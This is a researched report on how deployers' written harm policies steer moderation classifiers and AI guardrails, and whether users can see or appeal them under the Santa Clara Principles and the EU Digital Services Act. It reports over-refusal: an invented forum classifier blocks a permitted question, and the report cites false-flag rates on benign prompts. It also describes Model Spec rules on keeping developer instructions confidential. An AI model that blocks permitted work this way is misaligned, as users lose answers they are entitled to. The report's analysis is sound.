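# Can End Users See and Appeal the Harm Policies That Deployers Give to Moderation Classifiers?

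## How a deployer's harm policy reaches the user

Content moderation means deciding which posts, messages and images an online service will carry, and acting on the rest. Services that receive more content than their staff can read use classifiers for much of this work. These are models that label each piece of content as, for example, "violating" or "safe". Companies that offer AI products use the same kind of model to check what people type into a chatbot, and to check the chatbot's answers before they are sent. Such a check, which can block, change or log a prompt or an answer, is called a guardrail.

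In most older classifiers, training fixes the definition of harm. Newer policy-following classifiers take a written policy as input along with each piece of content and output whether the content breaks it. The classifier maker develops the model, but the deployer, the company or person who runs the service, chooses the policy and decides what happens when content breaks it. The end user, whose post, prompt or requested answer the classifier evaluates, usually has no part in any of this.

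The harm policy, the text a deployer gives the classifier, can differ from the service's published terms or community guidelines because the software doesn't require them to agree. For example, the public rules might have one sentence on cheating while the harm policy has a page of definitions and borderline cases.

### From labelled examples to a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the older method, in which developers label thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a policy and train a classifier on them. The classifier is not given the policy itself. It learns what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones, so it only approximates the policy. Changing the policy means retraining the classifier.

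OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes, with weights that anyone can download. It takes a policy and the content to classify under it, and works through the policy in text before giving a conclusion. A deployer can edit the policy and see the effect on the next post.

A model that has learned a general notion of offensiveness might label posts by that notion and make little use of the policy. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this, which is to train the classifier, also called CoPE, on the same content under policies that contradict one another. For instance, one hate speech policy might ban slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. A post can break the first policy but not the second, so the model has to use the policy text to get both labels right. The current version returns a single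 character, 1 or 0, according to *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model card from CoPE's maker, Zentropi.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety suits AI products in particular. According to Singh, Doshi and colleagues in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), it can judge a user's prompt, an accompanying image and the assistant's answer together, under a policy that the deployer supplies. If the deployer supplies none, the model uses a built-in list of harm categories. The newer Shieldstral takes its policy as a yes-or-no question, with optional definitions, and returns only a score, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

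The change gives deployers a written rule that they could show to end users. A traditional classifier's rule lies in its weights, and the guidelines behind its training labels describe, at best, what it was supposed to learn. A policy-following classifier works from a text that the deployer has on file. In *SafePyramid*, a test of how well models apply such policies, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue that supplying the policy at the moment of judgement makes safety criteria transparent and open to inspection. This is true only for people who can open the file, which by default means the deployer's staff.

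The policy text can also change quickly. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes how Zentropi, which Willner co-founded, took about an hour to produce a working classifier for requests to undress or sexualise real people. An operator who finds a flaw in it can revise the policy without retraining anything. This helps when a new kind of abuse appears, but it also means that a rule's wording may change within days of a user reading it.

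### What a harm policy looks like

OpenAI wrote its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* with ROOST, an organisation that builds open-source safety tools. The guide divides a harm policy into four parts: instructions on what the model must do and how it must answer, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from acceptable content, and short examples of borderline content. Early testing suggested that the best length is 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments), or about a page, though the model can give reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens. The guide advises writers to avoid words like "generally", state which rule takes priority when two conflict, and provide for manual review of ambiguous cases, all of which would also suit a policy for human moderators.

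OpenAI's suggested uses for gpt-oss-safeguard include helping a video game forum classify posts about cheating. The policy below is for an invented forum of that kind, where members post to one another and can also ask an AI helper questions. The examples mention aimbots, which are programs that aim a player's weapon automatically.

> CHEATING POLICY (CH)
>
> INSTRUCTIONS: Classify the content under this policy. Return 0 or 1, the rule number and a one-sentence rationale.
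>
> DEFINITIONS: A cheat is any software, setting or method that gives a player an advantage the game does not allow. Ways of hiding a cheat from anti-cheat software are also cheats. A cheat is working if a reader could use it in the current version of the game.
>
> CH1, ALLOWED (0): Discussing cheats, cheaters or anti-cheat software, including news, complaints and questions.
>
> CH2, VIOLATES (1): Sharing a working cheat, or asking the AI helper to supply one.
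>
> EXAMPLE: "Half the players in my match had aimbots last night." 0, CH1
>
> EXAMPLE: "Does the new anti-cheat software slow the game down?" 0, CH1
>
> EXAMPLE: "This aimbot still works after the patch, link below." 1, CH2
>
> EXAMPLE: "Write a script that hides my aimbot from the anti-cheat software." 1, CH2

A member asks the AI helper why the anti-cheat software flags innocent players. CH1 allows questions about anti-cheat software, but the classifier returns CH2, and the member sees only "Sorry, I can't help with that."

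This could happen because the policy counts hiding a cheat as cheating, and an honest answer about what triggers the software by mistake might also tell a cheater what to avoid. A careful moderator would probably still allow the question, because the member didn't ask for a method. But that argument depends on the wording of the policy, which the member has never seen.

### One decision, step by step

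Some content is never checked against the policy. Policy-following classifiers that reason at length are slow and expensive, so OpenAI puts smaller, faster classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner, its internal counterpart to gpt-oss-safeguard. In areas such as biology and self-harm, these flag anything that might be relevant, accepting many false alarms so as to miss little, and Safety Reasoner then reviews what they flag. ROOST similarly recommends fast classifiers for the first pass and slower reasoning models for the hard cases. On the game forum, the pre-filter might be a list of words such as "cheat", "aimbot" and "anti-cheat". The member's question contains one of these words, so it goes on to the next stage.

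The forum's software sends the classifier the harm policy and the question. gpt-oss-safeguard writes its reasoning in a channel separate from its answer, and the deployer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. More effort lets the model check a case against several sections of a policy, but takes longer.

The classifier then returns its verdict in the format the policy specifies. The OpenAI guide describes three main formats, and the choice limits what the deployer can later pass on to the user.

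| Output format | Result for the member's question | What the forum could tell the member |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | The question broke the cheating policy |
| Rule number | 1, CH2 | The question broke rule CH2 |
| Rule number with rationale | 1, CH2, "The user asks what triggers anti-cheat software, which could help a cheater avoid detection." | The question broke rule CH2, with a reason that the member can answer |

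OpenAI recommends the binary format where speed matters more than knowing the reason for a decision. Classifiers like CoPE and Shieldstral return only a label or a score, so a deployer who wants to name the rule would have to run a separate policy for each rule and track which policy raised the flag.

A member who learns only a rule's number learns very little. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents another family of policy-following classifiers, defines a policy as an ordered list of rules, each with an identifier that has meaning only within that policy, so "CH2" on this forum is unrelated to "CH2" on any other.

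The rationale is the most useful of the three to someone who wants to object. In the invented case, it would show the member where the misunderstanding lies. This depends on whether the rationale can be trusted, and the technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard warns that the model's reasoning can depart from the policy it was given.

The deployer decides what happens after the verdict, since OpenAI leaves it to developers to choose how, "if at all", to use the model's conclusions. The forum could block the question before the helper answers, or let the answer through and review it afterwards. If the member had posted the same words in a public thread, the forum could remove the post, rank it lower, or queue it for a human moderator. It could also just log the verdict, or count it towards a suspension. None of these consequences appears in the harm policy above, so a member who had read all of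 it still would not know what could happen after a violation.

When the classifier supplies a score, the deployer also chooses the score that triggers action. ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE* describes this in Coop, a moderation tool that can call CoPE. The score runs from 0 (confidently safe) to 1 (confidently violating), and a deployer might write a rule that acts only above 0.8. Lowering that threshold to 0.6 would catch more posts under the same policy, so the policy text is only part of the rule applied to users.

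Some of these actions are much easier to notice than others. A member whose question is blocked sees a refusal, but can't tell whether it came from the forum's policy or the helper's own training, since AI models are also trained to refuse some requests. A post that the forum has ranked lower looks normal to the person who wrote it.

### How often the verdict is wrong

OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. One is the time and computing it requires. The other is that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform it, so for complex risks a deployer may do better to train one. A deployer who does so gains accuracy, but the classifier then applies what it learned from the examples instead of the written policy.

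OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model got 46.3% of cases right on an internal test and the smaller one 43.6%. The test gave each model several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy, so these figures don't mean that the models misjudge more than half of all posts.

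A test by Zentropi comes closer to what a single user faces, though Zentropi makes a competing model. Averaged across seven topics, from drugs to violence, about 30% of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model's flags were on content the policy allowed, compared with 26% for Zentropi's own text model. The share of mistaken flags could well be higher on a forum where nearly everyone follows the policy, because there are far more acceptable posts to flag by mistake. Zentropi advises against using its model without human review for high-stakes moderation decisions.

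Naming the right rule is harder than spotting a violation. Zhang and colleagues gave models conversations with a chatbot and policies of about 16 rules or more, and asked for the exact set of rules that each conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model identified the exact set in 38.6% of cases when each rule stood alone, but in only 2.0% when the policies included exceptions and conditions that changed how other rules applied. A typical conversation broke five or six rules, which makes the test severe, and a policy with two rules should be much easier. When the researchers gave the same model the rules one at a time, with the relevant context already sorted, its score on the policies with exceptions rose to 42.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from applying a long policy all at once, so a deployer that intends to tell users which rule they broke has good reason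 to keep each policy short.

The same researchers found that models commonly make an error like the forum's. The models match a keyword in the conversation with one in the rule without checking whether the rule covers the case. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models tested, could mistake a statement the chatbot had attributed to someone else, or had denied, for the chatbot's own view. A question that mentions anti-cheat software and flagged players uses most of the same words as a request for help with cheating.

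### What arrives at the user's end

The makers of these systems designed the output for the deployer. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, describes the raw reasoning as material for developers and safety practitioners, not for general users. Singh and colleagues offer Nemotron's reasoning for cases where a rationale must reach "an operator or downstream system". Chakrabarti and colleagues would like CoPE to explain its decisions to the people subject to moderation, but they leave this to future work. For the member of the game forum to see anything, the forum has to build a way to show it.

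The forum would have to build different things depending on whether it wants the member to be able to read the rule, learn that it was applied to their question, or contest the result. To let the member read the rule, the forum would have to publish the text of CH1 and CH2, or something close enough to show that questions about anti-cheat software are allowed. Publishing the policy wouldn't show the member that the forum applied the rule to this question, because "Sorry, I can't help with that" looks the same whatever caused it. To contest the result, the member would need a way to bring it to someone with the power to reverse it.

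A service can do well on one of these and badly on another. The forum might publish its whole policy but never tell anyone when it has acted on it. It might send members a message that cites CH2 but give them no way to find out what CH2 is. It might have an appeal form that nobody uses because the people who could appeal don't know that a classifier flagged their posts.

An appeal also needs a record of the decision. According to the OpenAI guide, Osprey, ROOST's open-source rules engine, logs which of the deployer's automated rules called the classifier, which policy category the classifier returned, and the model's rationale. A reviewer at the forum would also need the member's question and the wording of CH2 at the time. The forum will have to save that wording if it edits its policy as often as the software allows.

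## What users are shown today

By default, users can read a service's public rules and, if the service blocks their content, a short message. They usually can't read the harm policy. Some harm policies are public, and a few are detailed and readable. But these are meant for deployers to copy, and a user who finds one can't tell whether a given service applies it.

The member of the game forum can look up a detailed policy on dangerous stunts that OpenAI published for other companies to use, but not the two rules that decided a question on that forum.

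### Four layers of rules

A moderated service usually has rules at several levels of detail, with a different audience for each.

| Layer | On the game forum | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public rules | One sentence against cheating | Anyone |
| Internal enforcement guidelines | Notes for moderators on borderline cases | Staff and contracted moderators |
| Harm policy | CH1 and CH2, with definitions and examples | Staff who manage the classifier |
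| Pre-filters and thresholds | The list of words that sends a question to the classifier, and any score that triggers action | Staff who configure the software |

On a large platform, the internal guidelines are much longer than the public rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that such platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion, so policy writers try to settle every case in advance. The guidelines grow as the writers add exceptions, and they often include instructions on when to send a case for closer review.

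The harm policy will often be shorter than the document it is based on. OpenAI found that each additional policy in a prompt slightly lowers gpt-oss-safeguard's accuracy, and it suggests that deployers with a long policy covering several topics compress each part to 300 to 600 tokens. Whoever compresses the policy decides which exceptions to keep. Suppose the forum's moderators have a paragraph on how to treat questions about mistaken bans, and that paragraph is left out of CH1. The moderators and the classifier would then treat the member's question differently, even though the forum believes it has a single policy on cheating.

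A service can also have two versions of a harm policy in force at once. OpenAI suggests that policy teams test alternative definitions on live traffic by sending some content to each version. Two users could then post the same sentence at the same time and get different results, and publishing the policy wouldn't show either of them which version had been applied.

Pre-filters and thresholds are the hardest layer to see. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that even systems with public lists of harm categories often rely on undisclosed severity data to decide when to act. Someone who reads the categories would know what the system looks for, but not how severe a post has to be before the system acts on it.

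Services such as Reddit and Mastodon leave many decisions to their communities, so a user may have to look for two sets of public rules, the service's and the community's. Either set could have a harm policy behind it.

### Published policies for deployers to copy

In March 2026 OpenAI released six harm policies for protecting teenagers, ready to use with gpt-oss-safeguard. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods (OpenAI, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). OpenAI took advice on them from Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, and everyone.ai, which works on AI and children. Each policy is a text file in a public repository, OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, so parents and teenagers can read it as easily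 as developers can.

A user could learn a lot from such a file. The policy on dangerous activities allows safety advice, critical discussion, and news reports that don't contain enough detail to copy. Its examples of allowed content include asking why the "Benadryl Challenge", a dare to take too much of an allergy medicine, is dangerous. Encouraging someone to try the challenge breaks the policy, and so does making a dangerous challenge sound fun, even without instructions. Each kind of content has its own identifier, so a teenager who learned that a post had broken rule DC1.a could look it up under "Glorification" and see that the problem was the post's tone.

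That only works if the service applies the file as OpenAI published it. OpenAI calls the pack a starting point and strongly encourages developers to adapt and extend it. A homework app might adopt the policy on dangerous activities but delete the exception for news because its operators would rather avoid the subject. If a student then asks for a summary of the news about injuries from viral challenges, the app will block the request, even though OpenAI's original policy gives it as an example of allowed content. If the student finds OpenAI's file, the block will look like a classifier error, but the classifier followed the app's edited policy, which the student hasn't seen.

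The licence doesn't require the app to reveal the change. OpenAI released both the pack and gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone modify a work and use the result privately. Its conditions on notices and marking changes apply when someone distributes copies, and a deployer that runs an edited policy on its own servers isn't distributing copies. The app could still add a line to its help pages naming the template, the version and the edits, which would be enough for the student to find the right text.

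OpenAI drew on its internal experience to write the pack, but states that the policies in it don't reflect the full extent of its own policies or safeguards, so the pack isn't a guide to ChatGPT's rules either.

Templates could still strongly influence what users may do. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said at the release that many developers were "starting from scratch" and that the pack would help set a minimum standard. If many developers start from the same six files, a teenager could be subject to some version of these rules in several apps without seeing the pack's name.

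OpenAI shares the pack through the ROOST Model Community, which ROOST launched alongside gpt-oss-safeguard. The community is open to all and has a public repository where people can contribute their own policies. Another policy, written by everyone.ai, covers chatbots that encourage users to rely on them too much or to treat them as an exclusive relationship. Still, OpenAI describes the community as a group of safety practitioners, and few forum members seem likely to look there for the reason behind a refusal.

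In one project from a hackathon that ROOST held with OpenAI, participants gave gpt-oss-safeguard controversial statements without a policy to see which ones it would treat as "good", and so find out what preferences the model has of its own. Such preferences could affect the decision when a policy leaves a case open, as CH1 and CH2 arguably do with the member's question, and users would not see them by reading the policy.

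### What an AI assistant can tell the user

The user of an AI product can at least ask the model, "Why can't you help with that?" The answer depends partly on how the developer wants the model to treat confidential instructions.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI publishes it because, as AI systems spread, people need a clear public framework for how those systems behave. The Spec gives OpenAI's instructions the most authority, followed by those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. The developer, called the deployer in this report, usually gives the model its instructions in a message that the user doesn't see.

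Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model keeps the wording of that message private unless the developer allows otherwise. It may share some facts, such as what it can do and which tools it has. OpenAI compares the model to a customer service agent who answers questions using a training manual they have studied but doesn't disclose the manual's text or "even its existence". The model should also avoid confirming or denying that it has confidential instructions.

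This secrecy has a limit, because the model must not mislead users by quietly applying a developer's instruction that materially changes the answer. In OpenAI's example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. Ideally, the model says it can't reply in miles and then gives the distance in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment would be misleading, and only refusing would be unhelpful.

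On the forum, this would mean that a helper told not to explain anti-cheat software should say it can't discuss the subject, so that the member knows to ask elsewhere. But OpenAI makes an exception for instructions that the developer has explicitly marked as confidential, so a forum could keep its helper from saying this by adding one sentence. Even then, OpenAI generally wants the model to refuse rather than lie. For example, a model asked whether its instructions contain a particular word should decline to answer instead of saying no.

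The developer can also choose to be more open. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop instructs its assistant not to grant refunds and to use empathetic language when explaining this. The shop allows the assistant to share the first instruction but not the second. A forum could likewise mark CH1 and CH2 as shareable, provided it had given them to the helper.

Anthropic's constitution, which plays a similar role for its Claude models, gives users a firmer minimum. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Deployers can't switch this off, but they can have Claude keep their instructions private, within the bounds of honesty, so users may not learn which rule put a subject off limits.

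OpenAI goes further for ChatGPT and its other consumer products. It commits to giving people "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour, and to disclosing more when it changes that behaviour significantly, for instance because of local law. Its *Trust & transparency* page also lists yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require it, reasoning that the principles may not make sense in every case and that users can always turn to OpenAI's own products. Access to those products doesn't help someone with a question about a decision made on another company's forum.

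OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a new arrangement around five values, including honesty and transparency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that developers still direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and that users steer the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The "red-line principles", the part of the 2025 document that contained the commitment on transparency, were also unchanged.

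OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026), so users can't rely on the Spec to describe what any assistant will do. The Spec does have a public changelog, which would be useful in a harm policy. Readers can see what changed in October and in the previous version, dated 18 August.

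All these documents deal with instructions that the assistant itself receives. A guardrail is often a separate model with its own prompt, which the assistant never sees. If the forum's guardrail stops the member's question before it reaches the helper, the helper may have no record of the question or of CH2. If the member then asks what happened, the helper can only guess, and the guess may sound convincing. So an assistant could follow its developer's honesty principles and still be unable to explain the block. The forum would have to pass the verdict to the helper or show the member the reason directly.

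### What the block message contains

Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a documentation page for the any-guardrail library, describes what the library returns to a developer after checking a text: a pass or fail, the raw verdict, and everything the classifier wrote, including its reasoning. The developer's own code then determines what the user sees, and a generic message such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" is the easiest to implement.

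The library files every failure under a single category, "policy_violation". A deployer that wanted to name CH2 in its message would have to find the rule number in the classifier's explanation, which may not include it. The library also appends a short instruction to the deployer's policy so that each reply ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". This is harmless, but it means the policy file on the deployer's disk isn't exactly the text that the classifier reads.

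When the library can't find a verdict in the classifier's output, it treats the content as failing the check, which is a sensible precaution in a safety tool. But the user may not have broken any rule, and a standard message about a policy violation could be false. The library labels these cases as parse failures, so a deployer could tell the user that the check didn't work and invite them to try again. A deployer that looks only at the pass or fail result will send these users the same message as users whose content was found to break the policy.

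Wrong verdicts are a larger problem. Mozilla.ai found that the classifier flagged 10% of harmless prompts in XSTest and 44% in OR-Bench, two tests that use questions which only sound dangerous. These rates would change with the policy, and such questions are less common in ordinary use than in the tests. But the member's question about anti-cheat software is of this kind, and people who ask such questions have the greatest need for a block message that gives a reason.

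Commercial services divide the work in much the same way. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails lets a deployer describe forbidden topics in ordinary language, and these descriptions amount to a small harm policy. The deployer writes one message for blocked prompts and another for blocked answers. Amazon can also send the deployer's application a trace identifying the topic or filter that caused the block, but the user sees only the message. Because the same message covers every forbidden topic, it tends to be vague. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns a severity level for categories such as hate and violence, and the deployer chooses which levels to allow and what to tell the user.

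In each of these products, the deployer could give a reason without new technology. The forum would need to keep the rule number the classifier returned, match it to a sentence a member can understand, and show that sentence instead of the standard refusal.

### Meta's chatbot rulebook

Outsiders sometimes learn what a hidden policy layer contains when the press obtains it. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

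A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the company's policies prohibited content that sexualises children, and that the passages in question were erroneous and inconsistent with those policies. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, but declined to provide the revised document. The public therefore knows some of what the rulebook contained before the story, but has only Meta's account of the revised version.

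The document counts as an internal enforcement guideline, since people were meant to apply it, but a harm policy could differ from the public rules in the same way. The forum's hidden rule, as the classifier applied it, was stricter than the member expected, and the refusal gave the member a sign that something was wrong. Meta's rulebook was more permissive than the company's public position, and someone had to read the internal text to discover the difference. A parent who relied on the public position would have seen no such sign, because the chatbot would have continued the conversation instead of refusing.

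### How to check one service

An outsider can find out what a service discloses within a few hours, without access to its systems. Harmless content is enough for the test, but the tester should first check whether the service's terms restrict testing.

1. Save dated copies of the terms, usage policy and help pages. Search them for the name of a classifier, a policy template or a policy file. If the service names a template, look for the version and a list of edits.
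2. Write several harmless prompts or posts that come close to a public rule, along with a few on the same subject that plainly don't. Submit each one more than once, since the service may be testing two policies and the classifier may not always give the same verdict.
3. Copy any block message word for word. Note whether it mentions a rule, identifies which one, and makes clear whether a guardrail or the assistant itself refused.
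4. Ask the assistant what it can't help with and whether another system checks the conversation. Treat the answer as a lead, because the assistant may not know.
5. Look at any test posts from a second account. This can reveal a removal that the author can't see, though a lower ranking is much harder to detect.
6. Write to the service and ask for the text it applied, the date of that text, and any threshold. Keep the reply, or a note that none came.

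A vague refusal shows that the service gave no reason when the user needed one, but it doesn't prove that a hidden harm policy exists.

If the service names a public template, the checker can also run gpt-oss-safeguard with that template on the same prompts. If the model allows a prompt that the service blocks, the deployer may have edited the policy, added another filter, or got a wrong verdict. The checker can't tell which of these happened without information from the service.

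## Whether the Santa Clara Principles and the Digital Services Act cover AI guardrails

Two texts describe what a service owes someone whose content it restricts: the Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard, and the Digital Services Act, an EU law. Both predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Both clearly cover a thread that the game forum deletes. It is less clear whether they cover the member's blocked question to the AI helper, because their definitions are mainly for services that carry what users post.

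### The history of the Santa Clara Principles

In 2018 a group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics met in Santa Clara, California, alongside a series of conferences on content moderation. They published the Santa Clara Principles, which asked internet platforms that take down posts or suspend accounts to release numbers on their moderation, notify the people affected, and offer an appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology were among the organisations behind this first version.

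A broader coalition rewrote the text in 2020 and 2021, after consulting more than 50 organisations and individuals. The new version lists fourteen organisations as authors, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and InternetLab. The coalition's history of the Santa Clara Principles gives several reasons for the rewrite. Only a few groups had taken part the first time. Critics, particularly in the Global South, pointed out that platforms offered more transparency and due process in some countries than in others. Platforms had begun to rank posts lower as well as remove them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many announced that they would rely more on automated moderation, and some suspended appeals.

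Twelve companies and services have endorsed the Principles: Apple, Facebook, GitHub, Google, Instagram, LinkedIn, Medium, Reddit, Snap, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube. The coalition's history credits some of them with notable progress but concludes that "very few companies have fully met the demands". The coalition campaigns for platforms to do more, and it gives no scores for each company, so readers can't tell which fell short or by how much. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Google and Meta now run chatbots, but they endorsed the Principles when these concerned posts and accounts, so their endorsements don't show that either company would apply them to a refused prompt.

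Endorsing the Santa Clara Principles creates no legal duty. The Principles state that they were not designed as a template for regulation, but they ask governments to consider how to encourage transparency, by regulation or otherwise.

The 2021 Santa Clara Principles set fewer expectations for small companies. Their "foundational" principles apply to every company that moderates content, whatever its size, and include publishing clear rules and giving users a way to get help. The detailed standards for notices and appeals are "operational" principles, meant for the largest or most mature companies and offered to smaller ones as guidance. A forum with three employees could therefore follow the Principles without meeting every standard they set for Reddit.

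### Whether the Principles cover a blocked prompt

What the Principles cover depends on two definitions. "Content" means all user-generated content on a service, paid or unpaid, including advertising. "Action" means any enforcement against a user's content or account for breaking the company's rules and policies, such as removing a post, ranking it lower or suspending the account.

A blocked post meets both definitions, even if the forum's classifier stops it before anyone else sees it, since the member wrote it and the forum acted because of a rule.

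The member's question to the AI helper is also written by a user, so under a literal reading of the Santa Clara Principles it is user-generated content, and blocking it under CH2 is enforcement. But other parts of the text fit a private question poorly. The Santa Clara Principles call the people they are meant to protect "impacted speakers" and suggest leaving a notice where the removed content used to be. A question typed to the helper has no audience, and blocking it removes nothing from a thread. The forum's staff could reasonably read the Principles as covering the question or as not covering it.

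The case for covering a withheld answer is weaker because the model wrote the answer. If the guardrail withheld it because the question broke a rule, the member could still argue that the forum acted on the question. But sometimes only the answer breaks the policy. For example, a member might ask how anti-cheat software works, and the helper might start to describe a way around it. The guardrail then stops the answer, but the forum has taken no action against anything the member wrote.

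A ban is simpler because the definition of "action" covers accounts as well as content. A member whom the forum bans for their prompts is therefore covered even if the prompts don't count as content.

Since the Principles are voluntary, a deployer can apply them to doubtful cases without first settling whether they cover those cases. The forum could treat a blocked question the way it treats a removed post, and say so in its rules.

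### Four questions for the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022. It applies to "intermediary services", which carry or store other people's information, if they are offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. For example, a forum run from Canada is covered if it targets EU countries or has a significant number of users there relative to those countries' populations.

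A company can run several services under one name, so the questions below are best asked of each feature separately.

1. Does the service store information that users provide, at their request? If so, it is a hosting service. A forum that keeps its members' posts clearly is one. With a chatbot, lawyers disagree about whether the user has asked for anything to be stored.
2. Does it also spread that information to the public, at the user's request? If so, it is an online platform. "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of third parties. The definition leaves out a public feature that is minor, purely ancillary to another service and unusable without it.
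3. Does it let people search, in principle, all websites? If so, it is an online search engine. A search box that covers only the forum's own threads doesn't count.
4. Did the service restrict the user's text or the model's? The duties to give reasons and hear complaints apply when a provider acts because information "provided by the recipient of the service", meaning the user, is illegal or breaks the terms. A post, a prompt and an uploaded file all come from the user. An answer comes from the model.

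If the answer to each of the first three questions is no, the service is probably outside the Act. (The Act also covers services that only transmit or temporarily cache data, such as internet access, but a chatbot is unlikely to be one of these.)

The fourth question can produce odd results in an AI product. The member sees the same refusal whether the forum's guardrail blocks the member's question or the helper's answer. But the forum has acted on the member's text in the first case and on the model's in the second, so the member's legal position could depend on a technical detail they cannot discover.

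Even when the text is the user's, Article 17 applies only if the forum has imposed one of the restrictions it lists. These include removing, disabling access to or demoting an item, restricting payments, suspending or ending the service "in whole or in part", and suspending or closing the account. A blocked prompt doesn't easily fit this list. Nobody else was going to read it, so the forum hasn't made it less visible in any ordinary sense. The member could argue that the forum withheld part of the service by refusing to process the question, but "suspension" suggests something longer than one refusal, especially if the helper answers the member's next question as usual.

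A deployer might also argue that Article 17 does not apply because CH2 is in its harm policy and not in its terms. This would be risky because Article 14 requires the terms to include information on the restrictions that a service places on what users provide, so the deployer would be admitting that it enforces a restriction it never disclosed.

### Which duties apply to which service

The table lists the articles that matter most to someone whose content a classifier has flagged.

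| Duty | Hosting service | Online platform | Search engine | Exemption for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14: explain restrictions and moderation in the terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Article 15: report on moderation every year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 17: give the user a statement of reasons | Yes | Yes | Only if it is also a hosting service | None |
| Article 20: run an internal complaint system | No | Yes | Only if it is also an online platform | Yes |
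| Article 21: take part in out-of-court dispute settlement | No | Yes | Only if it is also an online platform | Yes |
| Article 24: publish user numbers and, for platforms, extra moderation figures | No | Yes | User numbers only | Yes, but authorities can still ask for user numbers |

Under the EU definition that the Act uses, a small firm has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A platform that outgrows the definition keeps its exemption from Articles 20, 21 and most of 24 for another twelve months. A very large platform has no exemption, regardless of how many people it employs.

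Articles 14 and 17 of the Digital Services Act have no exception for micro and small enterprises. A forum with three employees doesn't need a complaint system, but if it removes a post for breaking its terms, it must still give the member reasons. The European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026) could easily mislead the operator of such a forum, because it describes the Act as applying to most platforms "except micro and small enterprises". The Commission explains elsewhere that all hosting services must give reasons.

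Article 17 applies only when the provider has the user's electronic contact details, so someone who uses a service without an account may not be owed a statement of reasons. It also excludes deceptive high-volume commercial content (roughly, spam) and removals ordered by an authority, which have separate rules under Article 9.

Two EU documents from 2026 leave the table unchanged. In June, member states' representatives confirmed a deal to extend some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) lists the laws that the deal amends, and the Digital Services Act isn't among them, so a company that has outgrown the small-firm definition can't use the deal to avoid Article 20. The other document, from March, corrects an error in the German version of the Act.

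All the duties in the table fall on the provider of the service, which this report calls the deployer. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard, but a forum that runs the model on its own servers doesn't send OpenAI its members' posts, and OpenAI has no contract with those members. If the forum instead sends posts to a classifier that another company operates, the forum is that company's customer. The Act's definition of content moderation includes a provider's automated activities, so the forum can't present a classifier's output as someone else's decision. OpenAI has these duties only where it runs a covered service itself.

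### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" and Reddit and Roblox "very large online platforms" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). A platform or search engine can get the "very large" label once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page lists an average of about 185.6 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

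OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, most of which concern the service's effects on society. OpenAI must submit to independent audits, give researchers access to data, and assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to, for example, minors, elections and fundamental rights. It must also report on its moderation twice a year instead of once, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Individual users may benefit more from a provision in Article 14 that requires very large services to publish a short summary of their terms, including the available remedies.

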